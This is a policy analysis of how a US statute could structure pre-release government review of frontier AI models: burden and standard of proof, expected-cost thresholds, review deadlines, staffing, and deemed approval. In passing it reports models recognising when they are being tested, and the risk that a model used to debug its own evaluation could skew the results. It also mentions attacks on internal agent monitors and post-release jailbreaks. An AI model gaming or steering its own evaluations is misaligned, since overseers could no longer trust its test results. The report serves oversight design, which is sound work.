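- The government bears the burden of proof. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer may release the model.
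- The government must meet a stated standard of proof. Officials have to be convinced to a set degree, such as "more likely than not", before they can block.
- Officials normally say yes. This is a policy about how they use their discretion, and they can depart from it.

A bill can adopt one of these without the others. If the government has the burden of proof but needs to show only "some reason for concern", it will nearly always win. Officials can also approve most applications under full licensing. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, approved 85% of nearly 38,000 license applications in fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Each of those exports would still have been illegal without a license.

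### How export licensing uses the phrase

Export rules use "presumption of approval" to describe a licensing policy. One paragraph in the eCFR sets three policies for a group of items that includes quantum computing technology. Applications to export these items to a list of partner countries get a presumption of approval, those for countries such as China and Russia get a presumption of denial, and officials review the rest case by case. A presumption gives the licensing officer a starting position, but the paragraph doesn't specify how much evidence should overcome it.

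The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also change its review policy immediately and without public comment. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip and similar products, when sold to China, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule took effect on January 15, 2026, the day it was published, without public comment. This change helped exporters, but BIS could reverse it just as quickly.

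An exporter that BIS turns down despite a presumption of approval has little recourse. It can't bring the usual lawsuit because 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts most export-control work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them.

The best-known figures on these policies in practice are for two blacklisted Chinese companies, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 licenses for sales to Huawei, about 70% of the applications, and 188 for SMIC, about 90% (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021)). The licenses were worth more than $100 billion in total. The law firm Barnes Richardson read the blacklist as imposing a presumption of denial on most of these applications. If that reading is right, the presumption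 had little effect on whether they were approved.

That reading is probably too strong. BIS replied that it reviewed some well-known Chinese companies under policies with no presumption of denial, and that most of the licenses were for low-technology goods, according to Tech Wire Asia's *The US is still approving export licenses for blacklisted firms from China*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee complained in its *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024) that only SMIC's most advanced production line had a presumption of denial. The figures therefore show that an outsider can't tell from a published label how often the agency will approve a license, but they don't prove that officials ignored their own policy.

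A favorable policy also doesn't make decisions quick. Licenses to send chips to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, by the industry's count, compared with 38 days for all licenses in fiscal 2023. BIS is supposed to decide applications or refer them to the president within 90 days, but 56% of respondents in CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reported average waits of more than 180 days. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. However, a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July also describes a slowdown, to an average of 62 days in 2025, and connects it to the loss of about a fifth of the Commerce Department's staff.

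The rules also include a presumption of denial for sending AI model weights to recipients based outside a list of allied countries. It comes from the January 2025 rule whose new requirements BIS has declined to enforce since May 2025 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*), but the text is still in the regulations. If an AI review bill only directs the Commerce Department to apply "a presumption of approval", a developer would get the kind of presumption used in these rules.

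### What "shall clear unless" adds

Congress can bind officials more tightly by writing the presumption into the statute as a duty. Under the Natural Gas Act of 1938, for example, the Energy Department "shall issue" an order allowing gas exports "unless, after opportunity for hearing, it finds" that the export "will not be consistent with the public interest". The D.C. Circuit (2017), the federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, held that the Department can refuse only with "an affirmative showing of inconsistency with the public interest".

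A later case in the same court shows that this wording favors approval when the evidence is inconclusive. The Sierra Club challenged gas exports from a huge project in Alaska over their effect on the climate. The Department had studied that effect but couldn't reach a firm conclusion about its size, since nobody knew which fuels the gas would replace abroad. Randolph (2025), in *Sierra Club v. United States Department of Energy*, wrote for the court that the Act "is not neutral" and upheld the approval. The opinion describes the problem as "Knightian uncertainty", meaning that nobody can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. Much of the evidence about new AI models is uncertain in the same way, and a "shall clear unless" statute would allow a model to be released when nobody can say how likely it is to be dangerous.

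In both D.C. Circuit cases, however, the Department wanted to approve the exports, and the presumption helped it defend that choice. A drafter worried about overcautious officials needs to know what happens when the agency doesn't want to approve. In January 2024, the Biden administration paused decisions on new exports to countries without a free trade agreement, and sixteen states sued. In *Louisiana v. Biden* (2024), James Cain, a federal trial judge in western Louisiana, described the Act as creating a rebuttable presumption and suspended the pause. But the ruling only required the Department to resume considering applications, not to approve any, according to E&E News' *Judge overturns Biden's LNG export pause*.

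The Alaska project also shows why a presumption needs a deadline. Its backers applied in 2014 and got the Department's final order in April 2023. The Act is stronger for exports to countries that have a free trade agreement with the United States. It treats those exports as consistent with the public interest and requires approval "without modification or delay". The same project got that approval in November 2014. An AI statute could use the stronger rule for releases that hardly need a review, such as an update that scores no higher than the version officials have already cleared. For all other releases, it needs a review deadline, and probably a rule that a release is deemed approved if the deadline passes without a decision.

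The breadth of the grounds for refusal also matters, because "public interest" is so broad that a determined department could usually find a reason to refuse. The same "shall clear unless" wording would restrain officials much more if it allowed refusal only on a closed list of narrow grounds.

### How sure officials must be

The Act should specify a standard of proof, because even a statutory duty is weak if officials can rebut the presumption with a hunch. This table compares three common standards. The entries are approximate because courts generally avoid putting numbers on these standards.

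| Standard | What officials need | Can they act if they put the chance that a ground applies at 30%? | At 60%? | At 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Specific facts that support the concern, even if it may well be wrong | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| More likely than not | A chance above 50% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clear and convincing evidence | A high probability, which lawyers often put at about 75% | No | No | Yes |

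"Substantial evidence" normally describes the test a court applies afterwards, which is whether a reasonable person could have reached the agency's finding. An Act that requires only "a finding supported by substantial evidence" may therefore leave officials unsure how convinced they must be. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court settled a similar question for formal agency hearings by choosing "more likely than not". A 30-day review of an AI model may not count as a formal hearing, so a drafter shouldn't rely on that default.

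### The cost of each mistake

The right standard depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Suppose that blocking a safe model costs B, counting both the developer's losses and the benefits that customers miss. Releasing a dangerous model causes harm H. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, blocking costs (1 − p) × B on average and releasing costs p × H. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

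p × H > (1 − p) × B

which rearranges to

p > B / (B + H)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, or "more likely than not". Criminal law sets a higher threshold because it treats convicting an innocent person as much worse than acquitting a guilty one. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad, as in William Blackstone's ratio, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

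For a dangerous AI model the imbalance usually runs the other way. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Release | B | H | Blocking is cheaper if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights published, so nobody can withdraw the model | $100 million | $10 billion | 1% |
| Hosted, and withdrawn after half of that harm | $100 million | $5 billion | 2% |
| Hosted, and withdrawn after 5% of that harm | $100 million | $500 million | 17% |
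| The same, but the model is worth ten times as much to its users | $1 billion | $500 million | 67% |

Only the figures in the last row justify requiring officials to show that danger is more likely than not. For published weights, that standard would make them approve a model with a 40% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, an expected loss of $4 billion, to avoid an expected loss of $60 million. The main difficulty with a strong presumption of approval is that the case for a demanding standard of proof weakens as the harm becomes more severe and irreversible. The presumption is therefore easiest to defend for releases that a developer can take back.

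How reversible a hosted release is depends on the harm. If a hacking model causes damage gradually over many months, a developer that learns of a jailbreak within days, as Anthropic did in June, could plausibly withdraw the model after 5% of the harm has occurred. But a user who gets workable instructions on the first day for making a pathogen still has them after the model is withdrawn. For biological risks, a hosted release may therefore belong nearer the top of the table than its business model suggests.

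H should also include only the harm that a block would prevent. If attackers can download a model nearly as good, a block may prevent only a tenth of the $10 billion, and the threshold for published weights rises from 1% to 9%. The unenforced export rule on weights uses a similar idea, excluding any model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best model already published.

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows p. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is little or no historical data on rare, severe AI risks and that a numerical estimate can give a false sense of precision. A panel of experts might tell a 1% risk from a 40% one, but probably not from a 3% one. The formula also sets very low thresholds for extreme harms. If H is $10 trillion, the threshold is 0.001%, and no test could show that a capable model's risk is below it. Some supporters of licensing would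 accept that result and stop the release. Others will think it shows why officials shouldn't decide releases by expected cost at all.

Even a 1% threshold permits a good deal of risk when developers release about 24 frontier models a year. If each had an independent 1% chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous release in a year would be about 21%.

### Choosing what the government has to prove

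A drafter can ease this difficulty by wording the ground so that officials must prove the model has a named ability, rather than that its release will probably lead to a disaster. Officials would almost always fail to prove a probable disaster, because attackers may never make good use of even a very dangerous model. Proving an ability is much easier. The Zero Energy runs, for example, are strong proof of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do inside a network with the model's safeguards off, regardless of how likely anyone is to use it for a billion-dollar attack.

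So Congress itself can decide what risk is acceptable when it writes the list of abilities, and then hold officials to an ordinary standard of proof on whether a model has one of them. If a ground requires that "the likely damage exceeds the threshold", the Act should also define this as the damage likely to result if someone uses the model in that way. Otherwise the developer's lawyers will argue that officials must prove an attack is coming.

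The standard of proof can also be lower for a short hold than for a refusal, because a hold costs much less. Suppose a fourteen-day hold costs $10 million and allows a test that settles the question. For published weights with H at $10 billion, the hold is worth its cost when p is above 0.1%. For a hosted model that the developer can withdraw after 5% of the harm, the threshold is 2%. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a sensible standard for such a hold, and "more likely than not" is sensible for a refusal. A hold is worth much less if the test is likely to be inconclusive, so the government should name the test in the order and explain how its result could change the decision.

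### The case for making developers prove safety

Many people who take the risks seriously would put the burden on the developer instead. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes this as approval regulation, in which companies must demonstrate safety through testing and analysis before regulators let them market a product. It cites aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors as precedents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar "release gate", where the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training if tests don't demonstrate that a high-risk model is acceptably safe.

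In such a system the developer would often submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. For a hosted model, the main claim might be that the release won't help an unskilled user break into defended networks. The developer could support this claim by showing that the model fails at the task even without safeguards. If the model succeeds, the developer would have to show that the safeguards withstand skilled attack and that its staff would notice and cut off a user who kept trying. Reviewers would then look for the weakest step in the argument. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use safety cases for some risks, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

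The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it has most of the evidence. It knows how it trained the model and what went wrong during internal use, and it has far more money for testing than CAISI. If the government bears the burden instead, and officials can't block a release when they have little evidence, a developer that suspects its model is dangerous has a reason not to run the test that would prove it.

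But a safety case is hard to make well when the science is immature. Engineers developed the method for well-understood systems, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that it can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. If developers must prove that a model is safe, a strict reviewer could reject every safety case because some unknown risk always remains, while a lenient one could approve a polished document that missed the real problem. Mark and Scher, who consider approval regulation sound policy, acknowledge that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Putting the burden of proof on the government may also be safer constitutionally, if courts treat blocking a release as a restraint on speech.

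### The developer produces, the government persuades

Most of the argument from evidence supports making developers hand it over, which doesn't require making them prove that the model is safe. Lawyers distinguish the burden of production, the duty to put evidence forward, from the burden of persuasion, the duty to convince the decision-maker. An Act can give the first to the developer and the second to the government:

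> (a) The developer must give the Secretary the test results, incident records and model access listed in this Act, and must run any listed tests it has not already run.
>
> (b) The Secretary must clear the release unless the Secretary finds, based on all the evidence, that a ground for blocking it is more likely than not met.
>
> (c) If the developer withholds listed evidence without good reason, the Secretary may infer that the evidence would have been unfavorable to the developer on the point it concerns. That inference alone is not enough to block the release.

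Because paragraph (a) requires tests, a developer can't benefit from not knowing its model's risks. Model access should include a version without safeguards, because Ziosi and colleagues cite studies in which testers who saw only a model's outputs missed risks.

The new rule for H200 chips shows that a duty to supply evidence can work inside an existing regime. Exporters must certify a list of facts and back them with data, including how they will keep unauthorized remote users off the chips. An independent American laboratory must check the chips' performance before they leave the country. If an application lacks the certification, or at least a commitment to provide it before export, it goes back to the presumption of denial.

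The same rule shows how such a list can grow. It caps a company's sales of a product to China and Macau at half of what the company ships to American customers, which is industrial policy and has little to do with whether a particular buyer is dangerous. An AI statute should require only evidence that is relevant to a listed ground, and let the agency add requirements only by published rule.

The penalty for missing evidence should also be milder than in the chip rule. If any gap in the evidence reversed the presumption, officials could defeat it by asking for documents that no developer has. The inference in paragraph (c), which lawyers call an adverse inference, affects only the point that the missing evidence concerns.

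Suppose officials test a hypothetical hosted model called Elm and estimate a 40% chance that it meets the biological ground. They know that its developer ran a trial with novices, so they ask for the results. If the trial shows that Elm barely helped, the estimate falls and they clear the model. If the developer withholds the results, officials can assume that they were bad. Together with the government's own tests, that assumption may raise the estimate above 50% and support a refusal. If nobody has run the trial, the developer must run it, and officials can briefly hold the release while it does. If the result is still inconclusive, Elm is released despite a substantial chance that it is dangerous.

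Many people could accept that outcome for a hosted hacking model, because the developer can withdraw the model and defenders can patch their systems, but it is much harder to accept for published weights that might help someone make a pathogen. A drafter could reverse the burden of persuasion for that one class and keep the presumption for everything else. This would amount to licensing for a small set of releases. Open-weight developers would reasonably object that they can't prove nobody will ever misuse the weights. The Act could partly address this objection by requiring them to show only that the model can't pass the listed biological tests, even after a serious attempt to train its safeguards away.

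## Setting the review clock: length, start, pauses and staff

A government that has to prove its case needs time to gather evidence. If the review period is too short, many reviews will end inconclusively, and the models will then be approved by default. If it is too long, developers of harmless models will wait longer than necessary. The right length depends on how long the tests take and how many people can run them.

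### How long testers have had

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that testers often get much less. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) collects published figures up to April 2026. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 confirms the entries for that model, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 adds a later case.

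| Model and release | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week, with at least 2 to 3 days of attacks on the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
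| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Under a voluntary program, reviewers can also get no time with a model before release. The UK institute had tested Mythos 5 but did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses. They usually lack time to design new tests, build the tools a model needs to do its best, or rerun tests that failed. The UK institute, for example, had three days to test Opus 4.6. It found no instance of the model sabotaging safety research, but warned that it had tried a limited number of scenarios. The model could also tell which of two conversations was a test 80% of the time. Apollo Research,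 which tests models for deception, first got access 12 days before launch. The model showed so many signs of recognizing the tests that Apollo thought it would learn little without new experiments. Those would have taken too long, so Apollo gave no formal assessment.

Short review windows work best for standard tests on a model that resembles the last one, but they work badly when a model makes the existing tests obsolete, which is also when a review would be most useful.

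Good information can partly make up for a short review window. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It used its ten days of access for a few tests of its own. METR called the assessment preliminary but could still conclude that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

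Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days. If testing takes the 20 business days the European code recommends, officials have about one day left to weigh the results and write a decision. Allowing enough time for both testing and the decision takes about 25 business days, or five weeks, unless some testing happens before the clock starts, which is often possible. For example, the UK institute tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final version.

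### How many reviews run at once

Developers don't wait for one review to finish before preparing the next release. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that Google had released its fourth model in seven weeks. The average workload follows from a simple formula:

reviews in progress = submissions per day × days per review

If five developers each submit a model every six weeks, the government receives 5/42, or about 0.12, submissions a day. On average, it would have about 3.6 reviews in progress with a 30-day clock and about 10.7 with a 90-day clock.

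The average understates the difficulty because releases bunch together. If submissions arrived at random, an office that could handle four reviews at once would have five or more about 29% of the time under the 30-day clock. Real releases probably bunch more than that, since developers tend to respond to each other's launches with their own. An office with a firm deadline needs spare staff for busy weeks, so in quiet weeks it will look overstaffed to anyone who wants to cut its budget.

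The formula counts open files, not the work each one takes. Five developers on this schedule would submit about 43 models a year. If each review takes ten testers a full 30 days, the office needs about 42 testers, allowing for holidays and weekends. At $300,000 each for pay and overheads, they cost about $12.5 million a year. A 90-day clock triples the staff and the cost if the same ten people work throughout. If they don't, the extra 60 days are mostly waiting, which delays the developer without improving the review. The team size and cost per tester are guesses that a drafter can replace.

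CAISI has roughly $15 million a year for everything it does, by Sexton's figure. It had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about two a month since it signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024. The total includes models that had already been released. The example above needs more than three and a half assessments a month, all before release and on a deadline. CAISI can also draw on TRAINS, a task force with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. These experts help in biology and hacking, but their own agencies can call them back. CAISI's leadership has also been unsettled. Its director, Chris Fall, took over after Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out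 within four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, expects a shortage of staff to limit testing more than a shortage of computing power. Running a finished model for tests takes much less computing than training one, but the government has to compete with AI companies for the few qualified experts. Khan estimates that the draft Great American AI Act implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. That would pay for the 42 testers several times over, but hiring them could take years, and they would need security clearances and classified computers.

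The Zero Energy results support Khan on cost. At a median of $168 a run, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000. But the UK institute has warned that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A model that fails with a $200 budget may succeed with $20,000. State-backed attackers can spend that much, so the office needs a computing budget large enough to run tests at that level.

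Developers could pay for the reviews. Drug companies have paid fees toward the FDA's reviews since 1992, and the fee for a new drug application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. In the example, a fee of about $290,000 per model would cover the testers, a trivial amount for a company that spends billions on computing. Critics usually object that an agency comes to depend on the companies it reviews. Congress can limit that dependence by fixing the fee in the statute and charging it whatever the outcome, but companies could still bargain over the law whenever it comes up for renewal, as drug companies do every five years.

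### What deadlines do to decisions

The FDA agreed to deadlines for reviewing drugs in exchange for its fees. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals then began to cluster in the weeks just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug label.

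Companies withdraw few drugs for safety reasons, so these estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff, including the economist Clark Nardinelli, replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records didn't show a statistically significant link. Carpenter's team corrected its data and stood by the conclusion.

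Using richer data, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that drugs approved just before a deadline had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggest that one reason is that deadlines cut short the final discussion in a review, when reviewers settle remaining doubts and decide what to tell doctors.

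Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, in which case the deadline didn't cause the problems. Nobody assigned deadlines at random, so the studies can't fully exclude this. The pile-up is much better established than the size of the harm.

Patents offer a cleaner comparison. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed American patent examiners through their promotions. An examiner spends about 19 hours on an average application, and each promotion cuts the allotted time by roughly 10% to 15%. After promotions, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, rejected fewer applications and granted more patents. The additional patents were also weaker, judging partly by how the European and Japanese offices treated the same inventions. Because the study compares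 examiners with their earlier selves, it largely rules out the possibility that senior examiners are just more lenient people, though promotion changes more than the time allotted.

The patent office is also closer to a presumption of approval than the FDA. A drug company must prove that its drug is safe and effective, while under American law a patent examiner must justify a refusal. An examiner who runs out of time tends to grant the patent, and an AI reviewer with the burden of proof would have the same reason to approve a model. People who want more releases may accept this, but some of the additional releases would probably be mistakes.

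The staff hours spent on a review probably matter more than its length in days. Two people working for 90 days give a model less attention than ten people working for 30. The Act should therefore require the office to publish the staff hours it spends on each review, so that Congress can see when a growing workload is reducing the time spent on each model.

The FDA evidence suggests that problems arise near the end of a review, so the Act could also require testing to end by day 20 and officials to send the developer their draft findings that day. That would leave ten days for the developer's reply and the officials' decision. Because 20 calendar days include only about 14 business days, testing would have to start before submission, or the developer would have to do more of it.

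Time pressure also affects the developer's own testing. Anthropic disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the systems for testing that same model, partly because time was short. It didn't think this had caused a significant problem, but it acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own results. A government office with a backlog will also be tempted to use the model under review to help test it.

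### Choosing the length

The three lengths proposed for the executive order were 90, 30 and 14 days. Fourteen days, about what METR had with Mythos 5.1, is enough to rerun known tests and check the developer's results, but not to build new tests. Ninety days is enough to build them, but the model may be out of date by the time it clears. It may also have changed, since developers keep training during the review, a risk Charnock and colleagues mention even over 20 business days.

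Reviewers also find fewer new problems with each additional week, and some problems appear only when many outsiders try to break the model. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its launch, but Amazon's researchers still found a new jailbreak within three days of release.

A wait does less harm if developers can plan for it. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advised developers to plan for a government access period of up to 30 days, and customers to prepare for possible delays. A company can use a wait of known length to train sales staff and write documentation, but it can't plan around a review that might take ten days or sixty. An equal wait for every American developer also affects competition among them less than it seems, although it helps foreign rivals who don't have to wait.

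Thirty days is a reasonable compromise if much of the testing happens while the clock isn't running, as some of it must. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave biologists three days to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and in earlier trials they had two days or four. But someone also has to recruit the experts beforehand and grade their work afterwards, so the developer should finish such trials before it submits the model.

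Testers could also work inside the company all year. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators continuous access to a developer's staff and systems, much like the access its own employees have. In one early example, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several unknown weaknesses. In another, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to delegate analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Testers who already know a company's systems would spend less of a 30-day review getting oriented. But they may grow too friendly with the staff they work beside, so a different team should make the final decision on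 a release.

### Starting the clock

An agency that controls when the clock starts can meet a short deadline and still take as long as it likes. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for national security risks, starts its clock only after it accepts a formal notice. Companies normally submit a draft first and answer questions about it, which can take weeks. Congress partly fixed this in 2018 by giving the committee ten business days to comment on the draft or accept the notice, but only if the companies agree that the deal falls under its authority.

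An AI statute can go further by listing exactly what a complete file contains and giving officials one chance to object:

> The review clock starts on the day the developer submits the items listed in this Act. If any item is missing, the Secretary has three business days to name every missing item in a single notice. If the Secretary sends no notice in that time, the file counts as complete.

The words "every" and "single" prevent a series of small objections. Without them, an official could find one gap in the first week and another in the second, and a 30-day review could last two months without a missed deadline. Three days is only enough time to check that the items are there, so officials judge the quality of a novice trial during the review itself.

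The file should contain the evidence the developer already has to produce, plus a description of the planned safeguards. It should also include working access to the model, because a developer that sends the documents on day 1 but doesn't provide access until day 12 has used up more than a third of the government's review time.

If the review clock counts calendar days, developers have a reason to submit just before holidays, because a 30-day review that starts in mid-December loses several working days. Counting business days instead solves this problem.

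Officials should be able to finish early. If they cleared half of all models on day 10 and the rest on day 30, the average review would last 20 days, and the five developers in the example would have about 2.4 models under review at once instead of 3.6. Staff would have more time for the difficult cases. But the law needs to require early clearance, because an agency can drop a practice that is optional. The American antitrust agencies ended the waiting period early for many harmless mergers until February 2021, when they suspended the practice. They called the suspension temporary, but it lasted four years. An Act could require clearance within two business days of finishing the listed tests if no result comes close to a ground for blocking.

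### A second stage for hard cases

Most fast regimes have two stages, with a short look at everything and a longer one at whatever seems worrying.

Under American merger law, companies planning a large deal notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If the agencies want to look further, they send a "second request" for more documents and data. Once the companies have substantially complied, the agencies have another 30 days before they must go to court to stop the deal. In recent years, the agencies have sent second requests for roughly 2% or 3% of notified deals.

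CFIUS has 45 days for its first review of a full notice and another 45 for an investigation, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances. If it refers the deal to the president, the president has 15 more days to decide. CFIUS investigations are far more common than second-stage merger reviews. In 2023 the committee investigated 128 of 233 full notices, about 55%.

Part of the gap comes from the regimes' different triggers. Companies must notify mergers mainly because they are large, and most large mergers are harmless. They file full notices of foreign investments because someone already suspects a security problem. An AI trigger based on size or spending would bring in many harmless models, just as merger law brings in many harmless mergers. A trigger that covers only models with a dangerous capability would produce a share of hard cases closer to the committee's.

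The share of models that go to the second stage determines whether having two stages saves any work. Suppose the first stage takes 14 days and the second adds 30. If 2.5% of models go to the second stage, the average review takes just under 15 days, and the five developers together have about 1.8 reviews in progress at any time. If 55% do, the average review takes 30.5 days and 3.6 reviews are in progress, the same number as with a single 30-day clock. Two stages would then help the developers whose models clear in 14 days, but the office would save no work and the other developers would wait 44 days.

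A single 30-day stage with one possible extension is simpler for a regime that examines only models above a capability line. The extension should be the 14-day hold for a named test. If the Act creates the extension and the hold separately, officials will use both, and a 30-day review will take 58 days.

This rule doesn't cover the most common reason for lateness, which is that the office is busy. Khan would prefer a time-limited extension to an automatic release when CAISI can't finish, because otherwise the review is weakest when the office has the most to do. But an office that can extend because of its workload has less reason to ask for staff, and Congress has less reason to pay for them. One compromise is to allow a seven-day workload extension for no more than three models a year, with a report to Congress each time, which would cover a busy month but not permanent understaffing.

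### Pauses

Officials can use each permitted pause to stop the clock without admitting that they need more time. In merger review, for example, the second 30-day period doesn't start until the companies have substantially complied with the second request for information, which often takes months. Major investigations commonly last around a year, although the statutory waiting periods total only 60 days.

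The clock should therefore pause only when the developer is late with an item on the statutory list, and restart the day that item arrives. Officials can ask for anything else they find useful, but the clock keeps running while they wait. If the developer refuses without good reason, officials can draw the adverse inference instead of pausing the clock.

If a developer strengthens a safeguard during the review, the deadline should not change, because developers would otherwise postpone improvements until after clearance. If the developer trains the model further and its score on a listed test rises materially, officials should get ten more days to rerun the affected tests, because the earlier results may no longer hold. A developer can avoid this extension by finishing the model before submitting it.

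Drafters can easily overlook how a government shutdown affects the review clock. The clock for foreign investment reviews stops during a shutdown, and the one in the fall of 2025 lasted 43 days. A 30-day AI review with the same rule could have taken 73 days. If fees pay for the office and the Act lets it spend them during a shutdown, testers can keep working and the clock can keep running.

### Withdrawing and refiling

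Even a strict clock fails if the applicant can be persuaded to restart it. The best-known example involves the Clean Water Act, which gives a state up to one year to decide whether to certify a project that needs a federal license. A state that doesn't act in time loses the right to decide. PacifiCorp needed certification from California and Oregon to relicense its dams on the Klamath River. Under an agreement with the two states, the company withdrew its request before the deadline every year for more than a decade and resubmitted the same one, often in a single letter.

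In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the states had given up their power to decide, because sending the same request again did not start a new one-year period. According to the opinion, 27 of the 43 license applications then before the federal energy regulator were waiting for a state's certification, and four of those had been pending for more than ten years.

The ruling left open how different a request must be to count as new, so a small change might be enough. The same court later held, in *Turlock Irrigation District v. FERC* (2022), that California had kept its power by denying requests within the year "without prejudice", which left the applicants free to file again. A state that isn't ready can therefore deny a request on day 364 and wait for the next one.

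Companies often agree to delays because they expect to be refused otherwise. In 2023 they withdrew 57 notices from CFIUS and refiled most of them. In September 2024 the committee let Nippon Steel refile its bid for U.S. Steel, which moved the decision past the presidential election. Merger law allows one refiling without a new fee. Antitrust officials also ask companies to sign timing agreements promising not to close a deal for some weeks after the waiting period ends.

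AI developers would probably do the same. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June without any legal order, so it would hardly have resisted a suggestion to withdraw and refile. A drafter can take away most of the benefit:

> If a developer withdraws a model and resubmits it or a substantially similar one, the days already used count toward the new review, but the Secretary has at least ten days from resubmission. No official may ask a developer to withdraw a submission.

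If a developer withdraws a model on day 25 to fix a safeguard and then resubmits it, officials have ten days to check the fix instead of thirty. Without the ten-day minimum, a developer could withdraw a model on day 29, change it and leave officials one day to examine it. The Act should define "substantially similar" with the same numerical thresholds that decide when an updated model needs a new review. It should also treat a refusal "without prejudice" as an ordinary refusal, which officials can issue only if they prove that a ground applies.

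The ban on asking for a withdrawal will be the hardest part to enforce, since an official can prompt one by mentioning that the review isn't going well. Banning all extensions by consent would also hurt some developers, because a company whose model is about to be refused may want another two weeks. The Act could allow one extension of up to 14 days, agreed in writing and published when the review ends, in place of the extension that officials can order themselves.

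## When the deadline passes: approval by silence and its record elsewhere

Some reviews will be unfinished at the deadline, however carefully Congress drafts it. Executive Order 14409 doesn't specify what happens then. Congress has four main options, and each gives a busy office a different reason to act or to wait.

| Effect of silence | What a busy office tends to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The release goes ahead (deemed approval) | Concentrate on the files that worry it and drop the rest | First trials of new drugs |
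| The release counts as refused | Let awkward files lapse without giving reasons | Requests for rehearing at the federal energy regulator |
| The file goes to a senior official or a court | Decide the easy files and pass up the hard ones | Disputed export licenses |
| The developer gets its fee back but still has to wait | Ask the developer to agree to more time | New chemicals since 2016 |

A deemed refusal gives the developer a decision to challenge in court, although it sounds like the harshest default. If the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) doesn't act on a request for rehearing within 30 days, the request counts as denied and the party can sue. For years FERC delayed such denials by granting itself more time, until the D.C. Circuit rejected the practice in a 2020 pipeline case. Referral to a senior official needs a second deadline and a second default, because that official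 can also fail to act.

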